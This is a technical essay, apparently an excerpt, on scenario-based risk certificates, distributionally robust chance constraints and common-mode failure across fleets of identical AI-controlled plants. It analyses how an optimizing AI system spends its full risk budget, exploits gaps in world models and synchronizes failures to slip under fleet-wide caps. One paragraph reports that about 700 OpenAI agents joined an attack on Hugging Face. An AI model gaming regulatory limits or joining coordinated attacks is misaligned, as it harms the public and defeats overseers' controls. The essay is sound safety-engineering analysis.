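Some problems have fewer support scenarios than variables. Finding the smallest disc that contains a set of points involves three variables, but two points at opposite ends of a diameter may determine the disc. In *Wait-and-Judge Scenario Optimization* (2018), Campi and Garatti base the bound on the number of support scenarios the solver actually finds. With 2,942 scenarios and an error probability of 1 in 100,000, a decision with three support scenarios gets a bound of about 0.75%. Their 2022 work on risk and complexity adds a lower bound under some further conditions, which could also let a regulator tell when an optimizer must be using a large part of its risk budget.

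The same idea works without convexity. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) set up the theory for procedures that turn a collection of observations into a decision. Suppose that k of the N scenarios would have been enough to produce the same decision. A decision based on a particular k scenarios doesn't depend on the other N − k, so if its true risk is above ε, it is safe in all of those with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over every possible set of k gives

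C(N, k) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

With 2,942 scenarios and k = 10, the bound on the probability of harm is 2.8%, after a further correction because k isn't known in advance. The convex theorem gives a bound of 1% for ten variables.

For a learned policy, k can be very large, because a trained neural network usually depends on nearly all its data. If reproducing the policy took 1,000 of the 2,942 scenarios, the bound would be 62%, which is too high to certify safety. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti proposed an algorithm in 2023, Pick-to-Learn, that is designed to keep k small. It trains on a few scenarios, adds the one that the policy handles worst, and retrains until the policy is acceptable in all the others. Only the scenarios it added count towards k. This helps if the policy can learn most of what it needs from a few examples, which is less likely when accidents have many unrelated causes.

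### Independent samples from the right distribution

All these results assume the scenarios are independent. If a developer records each situation ten times, 2,942 scenarios contain only about 294 different ones. For ten variables, that supports a limit of about 10% instead of 1%. Consecutive hours of a plant's operation are similar enough to cause a similar problem.

The scenarios must also come from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Calafiore and Campi point out that the developer draws scenarios from the same probability distribution that defines the risk in the guarantee. The developer doesn't need to know this distribution, so real observations can serve as scenarios. If accident C happens in 3% of years rather than the simulator's 1%, the plant that left C unguarded has a 3% risk. The same error about A, B or D would have made no difference, because the plant bought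 guards against those accidents. The guarantee is therefore most sensitive to errors about the scenarios that the optimizer chose to violate.

Fitting a distribution to the data takes fewer samples but needs stronger assumptions. In *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) show that a planner can break its risk limit if it treats the fitted distribution as exact. Suppose the town knows that surges are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and estimates only their mean. If it builds the wall 2.33 metres above the estimated mean, the wall has a 50% chance of breaking the 1% limit, and measuring more surges reduces the size of the excess but not that chance.

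They correct this by adding a margin for the error in the estimates. With 299 surges, a margin of 10 centimetres gives the town 95% confidence and brings the wall to about 2.4 metres above the mean surge. The scenario approach needed 2.9 metres for the same limit and confidence, but its guarantee doesn't require surges to be normally distributed. If very high surges are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the lower wall may be unsafe.

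### Rare harms

The number of scenarios required grows in inverse proportion to the limit. For ten variables and 99.999% confidence, a limit of one in a million requires about 29.5 million scenarios. A fast simulator may be able to generate that many, but nobody can collect 29.5 million independent years of plant records.

Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number by sampling only the dangerous region. If all the harmful events lie within the worst 0.1% of circumstances, a limit of one in a million overall is a limit of one in a thousand within that region, and 29,513 scenarios from the region are enough. In their own example, with 15 variables and a limit of 0.1%, about 2,000 scenarios replace more than 200,000. (The 200,000 comes from an older, looser formula, and the 2008 theorem would need about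 37,500.)

The saving depends on knowing how likely the dangerous region is and what happens inside it. Blanchet and colleagues assume a particular family of heavy-tailed distributions. For a chemical plant, the estimated probability of a one-in-a-million accident would come from engineers' models, so a larger sample from the same models wouldn't make that estimate more reliable.

### Discarding at random

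A regulator could forbid the optimizer from choosing which scenarios to discard. In *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, Cannon (2017) solves the problem on a small random subset of the scenarios, then counts how many scenarios in the full sample the resulting decision violates. This removes the combinatorial factor from the bound. Cannon warns that discarding scenarios to improve the objective could in principle produce the worst-case risk, because the gain from discarding a scenario may be correlated with the danger of doing so.

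In one example, Cannon wants a violation probability between 19% and 21%, with at least 90% confidence. The algorithm draws 100,000 scenarios, solves the problem on 15 of them and counts the violations. It repeats this 84 times and keeps the decision whose count is closest to the middle of the target range, regardless of its objective value.

Discarding scenarios at random improves the certificate more than it changes the harms. If the town builds its wall to withstand a random subset of surges, the surges that overtop it are still the highest ones. In the plant, a random subset of 100 years has a 37% chance of containing no accident C, and then the optimizer doesn't buy the guard against it. Accident D has the same chance of being missed, so which accident goes unguarded no longer depends on the cost of the guard, but it doesn't depend on the number of deaths either.

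The protection also disappears if the optimizer can draw repeatedly and keep the cheapest result. A random subset of 100 years includes accidents A, B and D but not C about 3.6% of the time. In 84 draws, the plant has about a 95% chance of finding such a subset, and it would then leave C unguarded for $8 million, as before.

### Barring severe scenarios from removal

Forbidding the optimizer from discarding any scenario with many deaths is more effective. The 2010 theorem covers any removal rule, so the guarantee on frequency stays the same under a rule that never removes a severe scenario. If the plant is not allowed to discard years with accident C, it buys the guard against C and leaves D unguarded instead.

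A regulator can also set separate limits for different harms. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) extends sampling and discarding to problems with several limits, each with its own number of samples and discards. The regulator could then require a large sample with no discards for deadly accidents, and allow a smaller sample with many discards for minor ones.

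If "severe" is defined as 100 deaths or more, the optimizer may still discard a scenario with 99. Several thresholds, each with a smaller allowance than the one below it, would reduce the incentive to discard scenarios that fall just short of a cutoff.

A ban on discarding also can't protect against an accident that never appears in the sample. If accident C had a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, 10,000 simulated years would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Engineers who know such an accident is possible can add it by hand as a scenario every decision must withstand. In a convex problem this doesn't weaken the theorem, as long as they fix the extra requirements before drawing the sample and some decision can still meet them all.

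## Does allowing for errors in the world model leave a safety margin?

Simulating more scenarios makes a certificate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the limit to hold under every model in a set instead of just one. The optimizer then usually takes risk until it reaches the limit under the worst model in the set, so the safety margin is only as large as the difference between the risk under that model and the actual risk.

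A single model leaves no margin, so even small errors at each step can put the plant over its risk limit. Suppose the model misstates the probability of any event in the next hour by at most one in a million, whatever state the plant is in. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, these errors can add up to 0.87 percentage points, so a plant certified at 1% could have a real risk of almost 1.9%.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err towards including too many possible effects. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, so they suggest listing possible behaviours and having the verifier check each one. At the plant, the list might include operators answering an alarm within a minute, within an hour or never.

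For a chance constraint, the requirement becomes

P( g(x, ξ) > 0 ) ≤ ε  for every distribution P in the ambiguity set 𝒫

This is a *distributionally robust chance constraint*. The optimizer still picks one decision x, and x complies only if it meets the limit under the distribution in 𝒫 that makes x most dangerous.

### Knowing only the mean and the variance

Suppose the town knows the mean m and standard deviation σ of the highest surge, but not the shape of its distribution. Write the height of the sea wall as m + kσ, and take any number u ≥ 0. If the surge X reaches the top of the wall, then X − m + u is at least kσ + u. Squaring both sides and applying Markov's inequality gives

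P(X ≥ m + kσ) ≤ E[(X − m + u)²] / (kσ + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Setting the bound equal to ε gives

k = √((1 − ε)/ε)

For a 1% limit, k is √99, or 9.95. A lower wall would fail under at least one distribution, in which the surge is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean with probability 1% and about 0.1 below it otherwise. The table gives the required margin in standard deviations. The middle column applies when engineers also know that the distribution has a single peak.

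| Permitted risk | Normal distribution | Any distribution with a single peak | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the town would pay $7.6 million more for the robust wall than for one that assumes normal surges. More data wouldn't help much, because a set of distributions defined by mean and variance never shrinks to a single distribution (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann 2018, *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*). Even if a million recorded surges settled the mean and variance, the robust wall would still require 9.95 metres.

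The extra height protects against severe surges as well as frequent ones. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* (Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) proved that when only the mean, variance and range of possible values are known, a robust limit on one probability is often equivalent to a robust limit on CVaR. The town's robust wall is therefore at least as high as the average of the worst 1% of surges, under every distribution in the set. But this protection covers only the height of the water, not the number of people it would kill.

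### Staying close to an estimate

Engineers who have an estimated distribution P₀ can instead include everything near it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the set contains every distribution within a distance r of P₀, the worst one takes probability r from safe outcomes and gives it to harmful ones. The robust constraint is then an ordinary one with a lower limit:

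P₀(harm) ≤ ε − r

Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, prove this for estimates that treat every outcome as possible. (Their distance is twice the one used here, so they subtract half of it.)

An r of 0.5% halves a 1% risk budget. If r is 1%, only policies with no modeled risk comply. If r is above 1%, a policy complies only if harm is impossible whatever the probabilities are, so no system with some unavoidable risk can comply.

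The plant can always comply because its guards are perfect. Here is what it does under a 1% cap when r is 0.5%:

| Rule | Left unguarded | Expected spending | Modeled risk | Worst-case risk | Modeled expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap | C | $8 million | 1% | 1.5% | 10 |
| Robust cap, no mixing | B | $16 million | 0.5% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Robust cap, mixing allowed | C, with probability 2/3 | $11.3 million | 0.67% | 1% | 6.7 |

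Without mixing, the robust cap happens to prevent the worst accident, because a 1% modeled risk exceeds the lower limit. With mixing, the plant again leaves C unguarded most of the time. The mixture can have a modeled risk above 0.5% because errors in the model do no harm when all the guards are in place. The worst-case risk is exactly 1% under either robust rule.

Jiang and Guan also use *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how surprising data from one distribution would be to someone who expected the other. This too lowers the limit, from ε to a value ε′ that satisfies

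d = ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′))

where d is the largest divergence allowed. To set d from data, they sort N observations into bins and divide a percentile of the chi-squared distribution by 2N. With 30 bins and 95% confidence, the formula turns a 1% limit into these lower ones:

| Observations | Limit on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.48% |
| 100,000 | 0.81% |
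| 1,000,000 | 0.94% |

Jiang and Guan recommend sets of this kind for industries with plenty of data, and sets based on means and variances for other industries. Each observation covers a year, so a chemical plant's own records would never contain enough of them to reach the lower rows of this table.

These divergence sets can also omit real risks. Chen and colleagues note that any event with zero probability in the estimate has zero probability in every distribution in the set. If the estimate is the raw record, that includes any kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. For continuous quantities, Jiang and Guan avoid this by replacing each observation with a smooth curve, which gives some probability to values nobody has observed.

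### Letting the observations move

An ambiguity set defined by the *Wasserstein distance* also allows for outcomes that nobody has observed. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, measured as probability times how far it moves. Moving 1% of the probability by one metre counts as one centimetre. The set contains every distribution within some radius θ of the recorded data, so a radius of one centimetre allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of a surge ten metres higher than any on record.

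Chen and colleagues show how to check whether a decision meets the robust limit:

1. Measure how far each observation is from the nearest harmful outcome, counting zero if it is already harmful.
2. Take the fraction ε of observations with the smallest distances.
3. Add up their distances and divide by the total number of observations.
4. Accept the decision if the result is at least θ.

The result in step 3 is the smallest change that makes a fraction ε of the observations harmful. If that change is larger than θ, no distribution in the set can have a risk above ε.

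Xie (2018) derives an equivalent rule in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*: the fraction ε of observations closest to harm must be at least θ/ε away from it on average. With a 1% limit and a radius θ of one centimetre, that average distance must be at least a metre, because in the worst distribution the whole allowance goes to moving the most dangerous 1% of cases towards harm. If the recorded surges follow a normal distribution, the worst 1% average 2.67 metres above the mean, so the wall has to be about 3.67 metres above the mean instead of 2.33.

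Unlike total variation, this distance distinguishes between policies that fail equally often. Suppose two policies each fail in 5 of 1,000 recorded cases. The first comes within a centimetre of failure in 200 other cases, while the second stays at least a metre away in all its other cases. Under a 1% limit, the test adds up each policy's ten smallest distances to failure. Five of these are zero for both policies. The other five add up to at most 5 centimetres for the first policy and at least 5 metres for the second. With a radius of one millimetre, the total must be at least one metre, so only the second policy passes.

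The check still doesn't measure how badly a case fails, since a surge three metres above the wall counts as zero, the same as one that barely reaches the top. Chen and colleagues also study a stricter version based on CVaR, in which a harmful observation counts as a negative distance. They treat it as an approximation that can perform poorly because it is too cautious. A regulator worried about severe harms might prefer that caution, because surges far above the wall make the stricter version harder to satisfy.

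The radius should be large enough that the set contains the true distribution with some stated confidence. But with K uncertain quantities (K above 2) and N data points, the distance between the data and the true distribution generally shrinks only like N^(−1/K). With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Xie therefore recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation, trying several values on part of the data and checking the resulting decisions on the rest. Taking the smallest radius that passes is another search over noisy estimates, so the chosen radius will tend to be too small unless a fresh sample confirms it.

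### The optimizer uses up the robust limit too

Let W(π) be a policy's risk under the worst distribution in the set. If the system follows π′ with probability q and π otherwise, then

W(mixture) ≤ (1 − q)W(π) + qW(π′)

because no distribution can be worse for either policy than that policy's own worst case. The exchange argument therefore works as before, and a system that can mix policies will usually use up any slack under the robust limit.

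The sea wall example shows how much margin is left. Each wall in the table below has a risk of exactly 1% under the worst distribution that the town allows for. The last two columns give its real risk if surges are normally distributed, and if they have the same mean and variance but heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| What the town assumes about surges | Height above the mean surge | Real risk, normal surges | Real risk, heavier tails |
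|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly normal | 2.33 m | 1% | 1.4% |
| Within 0.5% of normal in total variation | 2.58 m | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Within 1 cm of normal in Wasserstein distance | 3.67 m | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| Known mean and variance, single peak | 6.59 m | 1 in 45 billion | 0.07% |
| Known mean and variance | 9.95 m | 1 in 10²³ | 0.02% |

If surges are normally distributed, all the robust walls are safer than the limit requires, and the last is far safer. If the tails are heavier, the second wall fails to meet the limit because the true distribution is outside its set. That distribution is also outside the one-centimetre set, but the third wall is still high enough to meet the limit.

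Enlarging the set doesn't help with a danger that every model in it leaves out. Suppose the plant's AI system finds a catalyst that saves $3 million a year but has a 2% chance of causing a toxic leak that no model in the set includes. The catalyst uses none of the risk budget under any of those models, so the optimizer adopts it however strict the cap is.

Like any stricter limit, a robust limit can also increase what the optimizer gains from errors outside the set. For example, lowering the sea wall's effective limit from 1% to 0.5% nearly doubles the shadow price, to about $0.69 million per percentage point.

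An AI system may also change the conditions it was certified for. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that conditions will shift after deployment, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. A set built around past data won't necessarily include those situations.

### Robust decision processes

For a system that acts repeatedly, the ambiguity set covers the probabilities of moving between states. A *robust CMDP* is the problem

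maximize min over p of E[total reward]  subject to  max over p of E[total cost] ≤ d

where p ranges over the allowed transition probabilities. The worst p for reward usually differs from the worst p for cost, so the earlier linear program, which assumes one fixed p, no longer solves the problem directly.

Small errors at each step can add up to most of the risk limit. With an hourly error of one in a million, as above, the plant's modeled risk for the year must be below about 0.13% to keep its worst-case risk within 1%.

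To keep the calculation manageable, designers often assume that the error in each state can vary regardless of the errors in other states, so the worst case can combine the worst error in every state. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a plant spends equal time in twelve operating modes, and engineers allow for an error of two standard deviations in each mode's risk. The rectangular worst case has all twelve errors at their worst together. If the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, a two-standard-deviation error in the average risk is smaller than that worst case by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. If one faulty sensor affects every mode, however, all the errors could well be bad at once.

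If designers update a reinforcement-learning agent's multiplier using the worst-case cost, training should push that cost towards the limit, as it does with the ordinary cost. The agent's real cost is then below the limit by however much the worst case overstates it. Designers often approximate the worst case with a few altered simulators, such as one with a heavier robot and another with a slippery floor. An agent can stay within the limit in each simulator and still exceed it when the robot is heavier and the floor is also slippery.

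### A test on stock prices

Jiang and Guan tested robust limits on real data from 2008 to 2011. In each of 100 runs, they picked four assets at random from a list of 30, most of them large American companies, and divided them into two groups. Every thirty trading days they chose a new portfolio using the previous 2,000 days of returns. The robust portfolios had to meet target returns, overall and within each group, with at least a stated probability under every distribution in the set. The benchmark maximized the average past return with no limit on risk. These are the final values of $1 invested at the start:

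| Portfolio | Average | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, close to an estimated distribution | $1.118 | 0.194 | $0.969 |
| Robust, based on mean and variance | $1.010 | 0.166 | $0.823 |
| Highest past return, no limit | $0.991 | 0.507 | $0.499 |

Both robust portfolios beat the benchmark on average and had much smaller losses in bad runs. The one based on the mean and variance did best while the market was falling in 2008 and 2009. Over the whole period, though, it earned less than the other robust portfolio and had a worse 10th percentile, so its more cautious set didn't give better protection overall.

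The test doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because an ordinary chance constraint might also have beaten a benchmark that ignored risk. The results also describe final wealth, not how often each portfolio missed its targets, so they don't show how much of the permitted risk the portfolios used.

### Is the margin worth its cost?

Critics of robust limits can point to the 9.95-metre wall. A set large enough to contain the truth may require precautions that nobody would pay for, but a smaller set may leave the truth out. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to a version of this objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough.

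First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. But the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use. If engineers can't get r below 2%, they can't certify an imperfect plant at 1%.

Second, an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be operating in a world that can be modeled accurately. But a plan that works 99% of the time needs a much less accurate model than a certificate that the probability of harm is below one in a million. People might also be unable to inspect the AI system's own model.

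Their third reply is more convincing. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A lower limit could give the same protection as an r of 0.5%, but with an explicit r, a regulator can ask the engineers why they chose 0.5% and which errors it is meant to cover.

The strictest option on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is to use no model and require the specification to hold in every possible world. For a limit on physical accidents, that would rule out any policy that could conceivably cause one. This option is more practical for narrow components, and they suggest using different standards within one system, with stricter models for sensors than for social behaviour. The optimizer would then gain most from errors in the looser parts, such as the model of how operators respond to an alarm.

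## What happens when many copies of one policy hold the same allowance?

The limits so far have mostly applied to one plant at a time. Suppose a company installs the same AI system in 1,000 plants, and every copy meets its 1% yearly cap by leaving accident C unguarded. The fleet then has ten accidents a year on average, whether the plants fail independently or all in the same event. Almost everything else differs:

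| | Plants fail independently | Plants all fail in the same event |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents a year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 30 accidents | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 plants fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

Accident C kills a thousand people, so expected deaths are 10,000 a year in both columns. If the plants fail independently, roughly that many people die every year. If they fail together, nobody dies in 99 years out of 100, and a million die in the other. A *common-mode failure* is the failure of several units together from one shared cause.

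A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when plants fail together. Independent plants would probably have their first accident within a few weeks, alerting the regulator to the problem. A fleet that fails together has a 90% chance of running for ten years without an accident. Those 10,000 accident-free plant-years are no better evidence than ten accident-free years at a single plant.

### Why copies tend to fail together

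Copying a policy to many plants doesn't by itself make them fail at the same time. If the failure starts with a cracked weld, and welds crack at random, the plants share a weakness but fail at different times, whereas if it starts with a national blackout, they all fail at once.

The optimizer makes the second case more likely by leaving the same gap at every plant. A thousand human managers would probably skip different guards, so some plants would be ready for a blackout. Copies of one optimizer, facing the same prices and cap, all skip the guard against blackouts. Protection against shared events may also cost more, since a plant can borrow power or fire crews from its neighbours only if they aren't in trouble too. If so, the optimizer would skip that protection first, much as capped investors all leave the same market states uninsured.

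Copies also share their errors. If the developer picked a policy because a test underestimated its risk, every copy has the same undetected excess risk. The copies' random choices may also match. Under the 0.7% cap, the cheapest policy leaves C unguarded with probability 0.7. If each plant makes its own random draw, about 700 of the 1,000 plants go without the guard. If the copies all start their random-number generators from the same seed, there is a 70% chance that all 1,000 plants go without it.

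The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Those agents were exchanging messages, so the case doesn't separate the effect of a shared scenario from the effect of communication.

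Real fleets usually fall between the two columns of the table. Reliability engineers often describe this with the *beta-factor model*, where β is the share of each unit's failure probability from causes that affect every unit at once. If each plant fails with probability p, the shared event has probability βp, and the remaining failures are independent.

| β | Chance that all 1,000 plants fail | Standard deviation of the number that fail |
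|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10.4 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 31.5 |
| 100% | 1% | 99.5 |

Even when 99% of each plant's risk is independent of the others, the chance that the whole fleet fails is 1 in 10,000 a year. The model is crude because a real blackout might hit only one region. More detailed models assign separate probabilities to two units failing, three units failing, and so on.

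### A cap on any accident in the fleet

Separate caps for each plant don't limit how many plants fail together, so a regulator might instead cap the annual probability that at least one plant in the fleet has an accident. If failures are independent, a 1% cap on a fleet of 1,000 plants allows each plant a risk of only about 0.001%. But if all failures coincide, the chance of any accident in the fleet is the same as at a single plant, so every plant can run at the full 1%. The same cap therefore permits an expected 10 accidents a year when the plants fail together, a thousand times the 0.01 it permits when they fail independently.

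An optimizer that controls the whole fleet can take advantage of this. Suppose accidents A, B and D arise separately at each plant, and compare two possible causes of C:

| Cause of accident C | Cheapest choice under the fleet cap | Saving on guards | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at each plant | Leave C unguarded at one plant | $10 million | 10 |
| One event that hits every plant | Leave C unguarded at all 1,000 | $10 billion | 10,000 |

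The optimizer can also make failures coincide when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose each plant has to switch off its backup generator for one week a year, and a plant without a backup has an accident if there is a national blackout. The chance of a blackout is 1% a year. If the plants spread their maintenance over the year, a blackout at any time causes about 19 accidents, so the chance of any accident is 1%. If they all do it in the same week, the chance of any accident falls to 0.02%, but a blackout in that week causes accidents at all 1,000 plants. The expected number of accidents is 0.19 either way. Under the fleet cap, the optimizer chooses the single week, because that leaves nearly the whole risk budget for skipping other guards.

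A cap on the probability of any accident is the right measure when one accident is about as bad as a thousand. If a pathogen could start a pandemic by escaping from one laboratory, simultaneous escapes from several others would add little harm. Chemical explosions are different because each one adds to the damage.

### Limits on the fleet's total harm

The regulator can remove the incentive to make failures coincide by adding up the plants' risks, as the union bound does, and capping the sum at 1%. An equal split allows each plant 0.001%, however correlated their failures are. If the optimizer can divide the 1% as it likes, it leaves C unguarded at one plant, even if the cause of C is a shared event. The regulator also has to keep the total at 1% as the fleet grows, because a thousand extra copies would otherwise add another 1%.

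A budget for the sum limits the expected number of accidents but not how they cluster. To limit clustering, the regulator can cap the fleet's CVaR, here the average number of accidents in the worst 1% of years. In the fleet with a 1% risk at every plant, that average is about 19 if failures are independent and 1,000 if they coincide. Under a cap of 50, at least 950 plants would have to buy the guard against C if a shared event caused it. The independent fleet would already comply, even though it averages ten accidents a year, so the regulator also needs the budget for the sum.

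A tail limit requires an estimate of how strongly failures depend on each other, which tests of one plant in isolation can't provide. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is far longer than any test. A regulator without an estimate of the dependence can assume the worst, that all plants with the same gap fail together, and limit how many plants may have that gap.

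### Would different policies fail independently?

The fleet could use policies from different developers instead of copies of one policy. Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work doesn't guarantee this. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on input x. For a random input and two programs picked at random,

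P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Two programs fail independently only if the variance in difficulty across inputs is zero, meaning every input is equally likely to make a program fail. In practice some inputs are harder than others. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of them. If the failures are spread evenly over the hardest tenth of inputs, two programs fail together on 0.1%. If the same 1% of inputs make every program fail, two programs fail together on 1%, as often as identical copies would.

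Voting can fail more often than a single program on the hardest inputs. On inputs where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and larger groups fail more often.

Developers who each minimize spending on guards under the same cap would be close to the extreme case. Even if they shared no code or staff, they would all skip C's guard, so θ would be near 1 for whatever event causes C.

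Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million tests. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages.

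| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

In 1986, eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so similar teaching doesn't explain them. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In 2026, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' agents.

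Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of that gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.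 Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are mostly what a safety specification concerns.

The failures of these programmers and models overlapped for reasons that included hard parts of the task, ambiguities in the specification and the use of the same model. None of them was skipping precautions to save money. Policies that optimize under the same cap would also share an incentive to skip the same guards, so their failures could well overlap more.

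### Language models from different companies

A fleet of AI systems bought from several companies may also be less diverse than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even after adjusting for shared developers. If that continues, competition to build more accurate models will make such fleets less diverse.

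In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so errors the models share may not explain the whole difference.

Forecasting gives a more direct measure, since later events settle who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some answers may have been in the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured copies of the same model instead and found that ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for N forecasters whose errors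 have a correlation of ρ is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At the paper's average correlation of 0.68, even a thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging diversity by the number of providers or model families, and recommends measuring how the models behave. Developers could also train for diversity directly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a method meant to control how often individually accurate predictors are wrong together. Shared safety tests, however, may reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but can leave the programs less diverse. Similarly, if every developer's policy has to pass the same verifier, the policies may end up with the same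 remaining faults.

### Diversity by assignment

An operator can also assign different gaps to different plants. Suppose C and D each have their own shared cause, and half the plants leave C unguarded while the other half leave D unguarded. No more than 500 plants can fail together. The expected number of accidents is still ten a year, but the chance of at least one rises from 1% to 2%. A 1% cap on the chance of any accident in the fleet would forbid this arrangement but allow all 1,000 plants to leave C unguarded.

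Diversity protects against a known danger like C much less well than a guard does. Splitting the gaps halves expected deaths to about 5,000 a year, while guarding C everywhere and leaving D cuts them to 50. Diversity is more useful against dangers that nobody has listed. If a new catalyst can leak in a way that no world model includes, a fleet that uses it in only a tenth of its plants risks a tenth of the harm it would risk by using it in all of them.

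### Rolling out slowly

Operators can try a new policy at some plants before installing it elsewhere. How much they learn depends on the cause of the accidents. Suppose 100 plants try the policy for three years, each with a 1% yearly risk. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one accident during the trial is 95%. If the only cause is an event that hits every plant at once, the chance is 3%, the same as for a trial at one plant. The operator would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing the event.

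A slow rollout therefore mainly catches faults that show up soon after installation or arise separately at each plant. It also limits losses if a shared event comes early. For rare shared events, engineers do better to simulate the event, or to look for whatever connects the plants and remove it, for instance by giving them separate power supplies. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers already search for common failure modes and change their designs to reduce them.

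### The case for identical copies

Most research on shared algorithms concerns everyday decisions rather than disasters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed that if several firms use the same algorithm to choose job applicants, the average quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When firms judge separately, each adds information the others lack.

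Later work is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in its own model of hiring and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared system can combine many algorithms and so match or beat the results of firms that use them separately. That is a good argument about average quality, but combining algorithms this way doesn't prevent common-mode failure, because when the combined system is wrong, it is wrong everywhere at once.

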